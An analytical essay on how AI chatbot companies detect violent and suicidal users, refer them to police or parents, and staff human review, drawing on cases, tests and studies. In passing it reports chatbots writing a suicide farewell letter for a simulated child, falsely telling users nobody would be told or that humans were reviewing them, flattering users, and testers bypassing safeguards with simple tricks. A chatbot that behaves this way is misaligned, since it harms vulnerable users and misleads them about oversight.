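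The software had flagged the right account eight months before the shooting, and some of the people who read it saw the danger. A more sensitive classifier would therefore not have changed the outcome, but a different referral rule might have. The case also shows why a firm needs a way to settle disagreements between reviewers. Some disagreement is inevitable when the evidence is a few conversations, but a firm could decide in advance to send a case to an outside expert whenever, say, two reviewers want to call the police.

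The ban did little because the user opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for catching people who return after a ban failed to detect it. The company found the account only after the shooter's name became public. A ban takes away a tool that might help someone plan an attack, but it also ends the conversations in which reviewers could see the danger grow. Firms should put more effort into detecting the return of users they ban over violence than of users they ban for spam.

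O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which would mean the work began before the shooting. When a firm changes its criteria, staff could reread the accounts they recently banned for violence and apply the new criteria to them. There are few such accounts compared with the daily flow of flags, and reviewers have already identified these users as worrying. In the letter, OpenAI promises to reassess the software's thresholds periodically, but not to review closed cases.

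Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Canadian police said they had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns, so a report in June 2025 would have reached police who knew the family. It might have given them the information they needed to act, or they might have found no grounds to do so. O'Leary also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, which would at least save time when a case crosses a border.

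### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI reportedly used to make only 15 to 30 police referrals a year. In its October post, it said it had made over 200 between July and September 2026. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before. The number of users grew by only about a quarter between October 2025 and September 2026, so user growth can't explain most of the increase, which probably comes from looser criteria and a greater willingness to act after Tumbler Ridge.

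OpenAI now goes to the police much more often than the police come to it in an emergency. The company counted only 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI says that its referrals to law enforcement "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI's post doesn't give the countries involved, the kinds of threat, the number of arrests or charges, or any earlier figure for comparison. Without outcomes, the total can't support the claim. A total of 200 could include 100 referrals that stopped an attack, which would make the policy a great success, or two that did and 198 that sent officers to the homes of people who were venting or writing fiction, which many readers would judge differently. A firm can also raise the total at any time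 by lowering its threshold for referral.

OpenAI supports its claim with links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused the farmer of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. He got out on August 13, on condition that he wear an ankle monitor and stay away from the boy. He was therefore arrested around June 20, so this referral can't be one of the 200 that OpenAI made in the third quarter.

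His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators had to judge what he meant from half of the conversation. A sentence about killing a child reads differently after the chatbot has proposed the next scene of a crime story than after it has spent weeks agreeing that the child is possessed. The replies could also embarrass OpenAI, so it has a motive to leave them out, which is a good reason for a rule against doing so. A firm that reports a user should send the whole exchange, or at least enough of both sides for a court to follow it.

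Investigators can ask for more data. OpenAI (2025) says in its policy for governments that it discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. But legal process between two countries can be slow, and the man may be in jail while investigators wait for the data.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said which figures it will contain. The most useful would be how many people the police judged dangerous after a referral, how many they cleared, and how long each referral took. OpenAI could also count the people charged with serious violence who had used ChatGPT beforehand but had not been referred. This count would serve as an audit sample, and without it nobody can estimate how many dangerous users the process misses.

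Arrests and charges are imperfect measures too, as a case at Anthropic shows.

### What Anthropic and other companies publish

On September 26, 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on the arrest report, says that Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them because of their severity, and the company told the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary".

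Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting. The offence is the threat itself, so the charge doesn't show that she would have attacked anyone. A firm that counted the case as a prevented plot would overstate what its reviewers achieved.

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an earlier case that ended without an arrest. On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought an assault rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned his account. The man told a reporter that he had been joking, and as of early September the police had not charged him. An Anthropic spokesperson said the safeguards had worked "as intended", but the man would have had more than three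 days to act if he had been serious.

Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how fast or by what standard. He doesn't object to either report. Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a post about the clause from when it appeared in July, complains that good faith has replaced a warrant. When governments request data, Anthropic still asks for valid legal process, except in an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death.

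The harm clause is much broader than OpenAI's stated test because it covers property and doesn't require the danger to be imminent. The two companies may still make similar decisions. OpenAI's published test is more specific, so outsiders can tell when it has broken its own rule.

Police records suggest that a company may report threats more readily when it is the target. Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices, five of them over messages to Claude, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). In some cases its security staff doubted that the threat was credible. An employer has good reason to be cautious when its employees' lives may be at risk, but a neighbour or former wife whom a user threatens deserves the same caution.

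Anthropic reports that users filed about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and that it reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3%. These figures cover bans for every reason, including fraud and spam. The low reversal rate could mean that nearly all the bans were right or that the company rarely corrects its mistakes.

Other companies' documents mostly permit them to share information. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a Meta clause that allows Meta to share information with the police to prevent a death, among other purposes, and a Google clause for YouTube Kids that relies on a good-faith belief, as Anthropic's does. In 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email that tells parents how long their teenager spent on the app and with which characters. The email leaves out what they talked about, so a parent could learn that their child spent 14 hours with a "Therapist"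 character but not that the child was planning suicide.

### Why suicidal users' cases don't go to the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Altman made an exception for minors a few weeks later. If a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, he wrote, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

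The distinction between threats to others and threats to oneself is sound. The possible victim of a shooting hasn't agreed to the risk and can't protect herself if nobody warns her. A suicidal person has confided in the chatbot about his own life. An armed officer at the door may frighten him into acting, and other users who hear about the visit may tell the chatbot less. In the escalation rule's terms, a police visit to a suicidal person prevents less of the loss and does more harm when it goes wrong.

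But that reasoning is weak for a user who says he has already taken an overdose, since an ambulance may be the only thing that can save him. Crisis lines face the same choice and don't follow a blanket rule. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) studied 491 calls to the US suicide lifeline from people at imminent risk. Counsellors worked with the caller to find a way to keep them safe in about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter.

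Unlike counsellors, OpenAI's reviewers can't ask the person a question. None of the steps in OpenAI's posts brings a human into the conversation, so the user has to contact someone himself. ChatGPT gives a crisis line (988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an international directory elsewhere), encourages him to turn to professionals or people he trusts, and in the most serious cases tells him to seek emergency help.

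Anthropic relies on a similar method. *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025) says the company trains Claude to respond with empathy and direct people towards professional help, and Anthropic lists a protocol for suicidal users on its transparency page. Meta has gone further on Facebook, which said in 2018 that it had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people in a year. However, most people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts don't expect anybody to read it, unlike most people who post about suicide on Facebook.

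OpenAI has looked for ways to involve someone other than the police. In August 2025 it was considering one-click messages to friends or relatives, with suggested wording, and a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach through ChatGPT. In April 2026 it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, who would be notified when the user might need support.

A trusted contact avoids much of the harm of a police visit because the user has chosen the person and agreed to the message while well. The contact may also know that the user lives alone, or says such things when drunk. The feature will do least for people who have nobody to name, and isolation is a risk factor for suicide. Others may not set it up until they are ill. A firm could get more people to set it up early by offering it to every new user, as hospitals ask every patient for an emergency contact,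 instead of leaving it in a settings menu.

### The flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. His parents allege that nobody intervened and that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor told them.

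OpenAI answered in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used the product, and that he got around its safeguards. It also said that he had broken its terms, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

The scores in the complaint measure whether a message is about self-harm, not how likely the writer is to die. A student who asks ChatGPT about suicide in *Hamlet* could also get a high score. The pattern over time is much stronger evidence, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a boy's account to produce 20 such messages a week, many more than a few months earlier. Even a firm that sent only messages scoring above 90% to human reviewers would have had 23 chances to notice him.

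OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help supports the company's claim that ChatGPT did not simply ignore the danger. But if a user is still writing about suicide after seeing the same advice 50 times, another referral is unlikely to change his mind, and the repetition is a reason to bring in a person. According to the complaint, the software also failed on the day the user died, when it gave a self-harm score of 0% to a photograph of a noose he had uploaded.

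The allegation fits the New York Times's finding that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm in early 2025. The alerts to parents came after the lawsuit.

### Outside tests of parental alerts

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. If reviewers find signs of acute distress in a teenager's conversations, OpenAI may alert a parent with a linked account by email, text message, phone notification or all three. The parent learns only what is needed to keep the teenager safe and can't read the conversations. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17.

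Common Sense Media, which had rated the product an unacceptable risk, tested these alerts through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that no alert arrived when testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

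*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the testers got two alerts from 450 prompts in another part of the assessment. This does not mean the system failed more than 99% of the time, because a parent needs one timely alert for each crisis, not one for each message. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had also judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, which is not necessarily a call to a parent. The new accounts are better evidence because each represents one teenager. If twelve such accounts produce no alerts, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 22% of teenagers in the same position would trigger one.

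OpenAI disputes the findings. KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, an Associated Press story, quotes the company's view that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Linking two accounts can take several hours because OpenAI checks that the adult is the parent. OpenAI told Tech Times UK that it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once accounts are linked. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert.

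Three hours may not have been long enough if linking can take "several". OpenAI could easily check, since its records show when each test account became active and whether the software flagged the conversations. Even if the delay explains the result, the product has a fault, because a parent who has just linked an account will assume that alerts are working. The screen should say that they are not active yet.

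Dependence on account history would be a more serious problem than a delay, because a system that needs weeks of it will miss a teenager who opens an account tonight and writes that she has the pills in front of her. History helps reviewers tell a real crisis from a school essay or a test, so it should be able to raise a weak signal above the threshold, but a strong signal should be enough without it.

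Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests. If this funding influenced the verdict, it probably softened it, yet the organization still told OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the product is safe. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) had already argued against such a ban, comparing it to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until age 18.

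After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary across the mental health conditions they tried. This weakens the case for relying on the chatbot alone when the alert fails, because it may also fail to refer the same teenager to crisis help.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a similar result from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit (the article calls it the Center for Countering Digital Harm). Its researchers posed as children and judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful, or 82% when they used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. ChatGPT wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old, and in almost all cases the parents received no alert. The researchers chose prompts to provoke bad answers, so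 the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The missing alerts matter more here, because OpenAI built them for users like a child who asks for a farewell letter.

The Center also found that 19 of 20 user reports got no adequate response. The sample is small, so the true share that get an adequate response could be as high as about one in four. But the result matches the generic replies that Allan Brooks got from OpenAI's support team. User reports should be among the most valuable flags a firm gets, because a customer has already reviewed the conversation for free and decided that something is wrong, and a firm that fails to answer them wastes that review.

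### The harm a correct flag can do

An intervention can leave the user worse off even if the software works, the reviewer is right and the alert arrives. Research on policing, schools and therapy suggests how this can happen.

Police visits can end in violence. In the Washington Post's database of fatal shootings by US police since 2015, about one in five of those killed had a known mental illness. This figure doesn't measure the risk of a single visit, which is certainly far lower because a great many visits end peacefully. Coercion is a more common harm. Singer (2018), in the New York Times, described a woman in Ohio whose post about suicide led Facebook to call the police. She told the officer that she had no suicidal thoughts, but he said she had to go to hospital, willingly or in custody. He may have been right to insist, but Facebook's call led to the police exercising considerable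 power over her life.

Escalating threats to others can harm people even when there is no violence. The farmer in Brazil was detained for 54 days before any trial. That may have been justified to keep his son safe, but if he is innocent, it did him serious harm.

An alert can also reach a parent who is the source of the danger. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the identity checks by asking what would happen "if we connected a teen to the wrong parent". But those checks can't detect that a teen's real father is violent, and US government statistics consistently show that most people who abuse or neglect children are the children's parents. Even a short alert could lead a violent father to demand the phone and read everything on it.

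Many schools have some experience with this because they use software that scans students' messages and documents for signs of trouble. In *Hidden Harms*, a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 29% of LGBTQ students said that such monitoring had exposed their own sexuality or gender identity, or that of someone they knew. The share of students exposed must be lower, since the figure includes students who only knew someone affected, and exposure to a teacher is not the same as exposure to a hostile parent. Still, the survey shows that a system meant to find danger can also reveal other private information.

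A reviewer can reduce the risk by checking what the teenager has written about home before sending the alert. If she says that her stepfather hits her, the firm needs someone else to tell, such as a child protection agency. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was exploring a trusted emergency contact for teenagers "with parental oversight". That would work well in most families, but in this one the stepfather might be the parent providing the oversight.

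People may also stop confiding in chatbots. Blanchard and Farber (2020) studied 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. About 70% said they feared practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Clients know that a therapist may have to act, while many users seem to think nobody reads what they tell a chatbot. After the arrest in Florida, the sheriff warned that "you are never truly anonymous", which probably corrected that belief for some people who never threatened anyone.

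Some invented figures show when this effect would outweigh the benefit of alerts. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers a week would tell a chatbot that they are planning suicide, and that its advice prevents an attempt by 5% of them, or 50. An alert that reaches a parent prevents an attempt by another 10%. If every alert reaches a parent but a fifth of the teenagers stop confiding, the advice and alerts together prevent attempts by 15% of the remaining 800, or 120, compared with 50 without alerts. If only one alert in ten reaches a parent and the same fifth stop confiding, the total is 6% of 800, or 48, which is slightly worse than having no alerts.

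The worst arrangement may therefore be a well-publicized alert that rarely works, because the publicity drives teenagers away while their parents become less watchful. OpenAI could measure part of this by introducing an alert in some regions a few months before others and comparing how often teenagers in each mention suicide. Fewer mentions in the regions with the alert would suggest that some teenagers had stopped confiding, but could also mean that fewer were in distress, so researchers would need hospital figures as well.

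A chatbot that can set off an alert should also say so when a user asks, in words that the firm has written and checked beforehand. A Common Sense Media director told Futurism that ChatGPT assures teenagers that it won't tell anybody about their conversations. If an alert then goes out, the teenager learns that she was given a false assurance when she trusted the chatbot most. Brooks received the opposite assurance, that people were reviewing his case, which was also false.

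## How well do human reviewers do the job, and what does it cost in privacy?

An alert to a parent or a call to the police usually has to wait until a person opens the case. According to Pulitzer Center's investigation, a tiny OpenAI team can't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. Sarah, who used to do the job, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

In August 2025, OpenAI described the reviewers who handle threats to others as "a small team". It does not seem to have published how many reviewers it has, how many cases are waiting or how long they wait, so outsiders can't tell whether the team has caught up. The work has since grown. OpenAI first added alerts to parents, and its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on May 7, 2026 that the trusted-contact feature was starting to roll out. Trained reviewers review a case before the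 contact is alerted, which should prevent many false alerts but gives the reviewers more to read.

Users' reports may be waiting too. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). In September 2025, researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin used OpenAI's reporting form to send the 20 most harmful answers from two conversations, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. All the reports came from one account, so they are weak evidence about how OpenAI treats reports in general. But one good reply to the girl would have been enough, and we would expect a team with more cases than it can handle to leave reports unanswered.

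### Why delays grow suddenly

A review team can seem to cope for months and then fall hours behind after a small increase in work. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and take random amounts of time, and the team works like one fast reviewer who takes them in order. If the team can handle ten cases an hour, the average time in hours from a case's arrival to the end of its review is 1 ÷ (10 − cases arriving per hour).

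| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the team is busy | Average time until a case is finished | Cases that take more than an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1% |
| 7 | 70% | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 37% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 90% |

The delay grows because the team needs spare time to recover from busy periods and can't save idle minutes for later. If ten extra cases come in at once, a team that can review ten cases an hour and normally receives nine shortens the backlog by one case an hour, so it needs about ten hours to clear it. With 9.9 arrivals an hour, it needs about 100 hours. At more than ten arrivals an hour, the backlog grows until the firm adds staff or stops reading some of the cases.

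A firm that lowers its classifier's threshold and gets 10% more flags can therefore turn a one-hour delay into a ten-hour one. Conversely, if the team with 9.9 arrivals an hour could handle 11 cases an hour instead of ten, its average delay would fall from ten hours to about 55 minutes. The delay stays short when reviewers are idle for a tenth of their shift, so a manager who cuts the team to remove that idle time would lengthen the delay.

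OpenAI says it strives to review possible notifications to trusted contacts in under an hour. If reviews took an hour on average, 37% of cases would miss that target. To finish 95% within the hour, the team in the example could accept only seven cases an hour and would be idle 30% of the time.

Giving urgent cases priority is a cheaper way to help. Suppose one of the 9.9 cases an hour is urgent, and reviewers always take urgent cases next. Urgent cases then take about 13 minutes on average, while the others take about 11 hours. But the firm has to sort the cases correctly, because an overdose that the software files as ordinary will wait longer than before.

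Real queues are usually worse than the model predicts, because people in distress don't write at an even rate through the day and reviewers aren't always on duty. Reviewers can respond to a backlog by reading faster, but then they are likely to miss more.

### Missing what is rare

People are bad at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. The rarer tools were no harder to see, but the volunteers had learned that the answer was nearly always no, so they gave up looking sooner.

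Reading a conversation is a different task, but Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found a similar effect with text. In *Hacking the Human*, volunteers sorting emails did worse when 1% of the emails were malicious than when 20% were.

This gives a firm another reason to put a second filter in front of its reviewers. In the example of a million conversations a day, the classifier alone sends reviewers about 5,000 cases, of which 90 (1.8%) are emergencies. If reviewers missed 30% of them, as the volunteers did when targets were rarest, they would catch 63. The second filter loses 4.5 emergencies, but about 15% of the cases left in the queue are real. If reviewers then missed 16%, they would catch 72, nine more than without the filter, and the firm would save 94 shifts of reading.

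Audit samples have the opposite problem. In the same example, only one unflagged conversation in 100,000 is an emergency, far rarer than anything in these experiments. If reviewers overlook half of the emergencies in the sample, the firm will estimate that its classifier missed five emergencies instead of ten, and that its recall is 95% instead of 90%.

Tiredness may add to the misses. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Professionals at work may stay more accurate than volunteers doing a dull task. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested this with the breast X-rays of about 1.2 million women in England. Two people read each woman's X-rays. In half of the batches, the second reader worked in reverse order, so that the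 two readers would be freshest for different women. If tiredness had mattered much, readers should have found more cancers in the reversed batches, but they did not. The batches were fairly short and the readers were specialists, so the result supports having trained people work in short blocks. It provides little evidence about how well people review at the end of an eight-hour shift of reading about suicide.

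### Deferring to the software

A reviewer who sees the software's score before reading the case may simply agree with it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays, each with a suggested rating they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

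Training in how AI fails does not seem to stop people from being misled by its errors. In a 2025 experiment by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six pieces of advice. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

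Both studies used far more wrong suggestions than a good system would produce. A small experiment needs them, but they exaggerate the damage the software's mistakes would do in ordinary use. The studies still show which reviewers are likely to catch those mistakes. If an inexperienced reviewer follows a wrong score four times out of five, that reviewer will correct few of the software's errors.

Reviewers may also lose skill by using the software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The study was not randomized, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. If the effect is real, reviewers who see only what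 a classifier sends them could become worse at recognizing what it misses.

Crisis reviewers are also under pressure to dismiss flags, because most of the flags they see are false. In hospitals, prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs, and a review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many of the overrides were correct, but a person who has rightly dismissed six cases in a row may read the seventh less carefully.

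One remedy is to hide the score until the reviewer has written down a first judgment. When Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried this with radiologists, the radiologists agreed with the AI less often, including when it was right, so a firm would have to test whether the change helps on balance. It is most likely to help when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. This fits a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but tended to do better together where people alone had outperformed the AI.

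### Reviewers who disagree

The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI often disagreed about what a good answer was. Judging whether a user is in danger may be easier. Shing and colleagues (2018) asked suicide prevention specialists to read Reddit posts and sort the writers into four levels of suicide risk. The specialists' agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Untrained people hired online reached 0.55 on the same kind of task.

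The gap is a good argument for hiring specialists, but agreement doesn't show that the judgments were accurate, because nobody knew what later happened to the people who wrote the posts. Franklin and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years that did follow people over time, and found that the known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance.

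Reviewers should therefore give more weight to what a person says is happening now than to predictions about what they will do later. Two reviewers can agree that a user says he has pills in front of him, and that is enough for them to act. They are much less likely to correctly predict which of 50 lonely users will attempt suicide in the next few months.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

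Some people take this evidence as a reason to distrust human review altogether. Ben Green makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies under which an official must be able to check or overrule an algorithm, such as one that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. He argues that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, when most research finds that they can't. He also argues that the policies make it acceptable to use a faulty system, because a person is supposedly watching, and shift the blame for its errors from the agency and the seller to the official who uses it.

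The argument applies fairly well to chatbots. A firm that announces "trained reviewers" makes its product look safer whether or not the reviewers have time to read the conversations, and Allan Brooks was reassured by human review that did not exist. If a user dies after a reviewer dismissed the case, the reviewer's mistake is the visible one, even though someone else set the threshold and decided how many people to hire.

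One good reply is that people sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault had caused staff to see some incorrect risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They could also see the caller's account and the family's records, which probably helped them notice the discrepancy.

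Another reply is that the value of oversight depends on the alternative. If oversight of an algorithm fails, Green would have the agency decide cases without the algorithm, which it can often do. But a chatbot already talks to a billion people, and firing the reviewers would leave those people using it with nobody to notice emergencies, so a reviewer who catches a third of them is much better than none.

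Green would keep human judgment, but he wants an agency to show in advance, with evidence, that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case. Firms could meet the same demand, which would mean they stop citing their reviewers as a reason to trust a product until they have measured how many dangers those reviewers find.

### The Swedish mammography trial

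Breast cancer screening in Sweden has produced that kind of evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of a randomized trial with about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each X-ray, as is usual in Europe. For the other half, software first scored each X-ray's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the X-rays that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. These radiologists could also see which areas the software had marked as suspicious.

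Screening with the software found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which count as missed, were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that screening with the software missed no more cancers than screening without it. Interim results had shown that the software also cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. Dropping the second reader for every woman would have cut it by 50%, so the software was reserving nearly all second readings for the few women most likely to need them.

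This is the strongest evidence that software can direct people's attention well. It is also a reason not to give the experiments on deference too much weight. The Swedish radiologists may sometimes have followed a wrong score, but the software was right often enough that the women did better overall.

The trial's result would be hard to reproduce in chat review. At least one person still read every woman's X-ray, and a low score only removed the second reader, whereas nobody reads a conversation with a low score. Cancer was also much more common in the trial, at about six in 1,000 women, than emergencies were in the earlier example, at one in 10,000 conversations.

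No test can settle what a user meant by a sentence about wanting to disappear, the way a tissue sample can settle what a shadow on an X-ray is. Reviewers also have less time than doctors reading X-rays, because a suicidal crisis can pass or end in death before the morning, while a tumour grows over months. Unlike an X-ray, a conversation keeps changing while it waits for review, and the chatbot may calm the user or make things worse before the reviewer gets to it.

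The trial could count its misses because the researchers later found out which women had cancer. An AI firm rarely learns what happened to a user who stopped writing. They may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. With users' consent, firms could find out in some cases by working with health authorities and researchers. Until they do, they can't make the comparison that makes the Swedish result convincing.

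### What meaningful review requires

A reviewer needs enough time and context to understand the case. Brooks exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer with ten minutes would see 0.25% of the conversation. In long cases, reviewers need a way to find the turning points, such as the first message in which the user mentioned a mission. They also need to see what came before an ambiguous message. A user who writes "tonight is the night" may be about to propose to his girlfriend, and the previous page will usually make that clear.

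Reviewers also need clinical training or quick access to someone who has it, as OpenAI's reviewers do. And they need useful ways to respond. If they can only ban the user or close the file, they cannot help someone who is suicidal, however good their judgment.

The firm can plant test cases to measure what share of emergencies its reviewers miss. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Clinicians could write conversations that resemble real emergencies, and the firm could mix 15 a day into the queue of 585. After 20 days, it would have 300 tests. If reviewers missed 30 of them, the firm could put the miss rate at 10%, give or take about 3.4 percentage points. The software must show the reviewer that a case was a test before anyone calls an ambulance.

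Planted cases might also make reviewers better, because they make emergencies less rare. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that volunteers missed fewer rare targets after short blocks of practice in which targets were common and feedback was immediate.

A second reader catches some of what the first one overlooks. If each missed 16% of emergencies and their mistakes were unrelated, only 2.6% of emergencies would be missed by both. Their mistakes will be related, since a user who hides his intentions well deceives both, so the real gain is smaller. Reading all 585 cases a second time would take another 12 shifts. The firm could instead give a second reader only the 100 dismissed cases with the highest scores, which would take about two shifts. The second reader should not know what the first one decided.

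Finally, the firm has to measure the whole process, because losses at each step compound. The table shows what happens to 100 emergencies in the earlier example, assuming reviewers recognize 84% of the emergencies they see and get to half of those in time.

| Step | Emergencies left, of 100 |
|---|---|
| The classifier flags the conversation | 90 |
| The second filter keeps it | 85.5 |
| A reviewer recognizes the danger | 72 |
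| The reviewer acts in time | 36 |

Every step except the last looks adequate on its own, but two in three users still get no useful help. In this example, the firm would help the most additional users by hiring more reviewers. If reviewers reached 90% of the recognized cases in time, the number of users helped would rise from 36 to 65. A perfect classifier and a perfect second filter, with the same slow reviewers, would raise it only to 42.

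### Project Lily

More reviewers would also read more private conversations, most of them harmless. About 500 of the 585 cases a day in the example are false alarms. At 100 million conversations a day, reviewers would read the private conversations of about 50,000 people a day who were in no danger.

The escalation rule can count this intrusion as part of the cost of a review. In the earlier example, a review cost $20 in staff time and expected harm, and the firm's threshold was 0.2%. The threshold rises to 0.25% if the firm counts the intrusion as $5 of harm, and to 1.2% if it counts it as $100. At 1.2%, many real emergencies would go unread. No market sets a dollar value for the intrusion, and people would disagree widely about it. Someone who has just told a chatbot about an abortion or a crime may set it very high.

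But much of the reading at OpenAI has nothing to do with emergencies. Cox (2026) used leaked documents and real prompts in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* to show that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and criticize ChatGPT's replies. The purpose is to improve the answers, for example by teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. This may well make the product safer for everyone, since flattery caused much of the harm in 2025, but it doesn't get help to the person who wrote the message.

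OpenAI found hundreds of people to read chats for quality, while a "small team" read them for signs of danger. The two jobs need different skills, and the small team may have changed in size since August 2025. Still, a company that can organize hundreds of people to check quality can't easily argue that human review for danger is impossible.

Contractors who rate answers sometimes come across a user in crisis. They don't see usernames, which protects users but means that a contractor can't identify the person who needs help. A firm can solve this by giving each conversation a random case number. The contractor reports the number, and a crisis reviewer with greater access looks up the account.

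Details other than names can identify people. A user who mentions being the only midwife in a small town, for example, is easy to find. Cox reports that OpenAI admits sensitive details can get through its attempts to remove them. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that OpenAI removes these details with a model called Privacy Filter, which OpenAI says can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Contractors may also see a summary of the user's memories, the facts ChatGPT has kept from earlier chats. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live.

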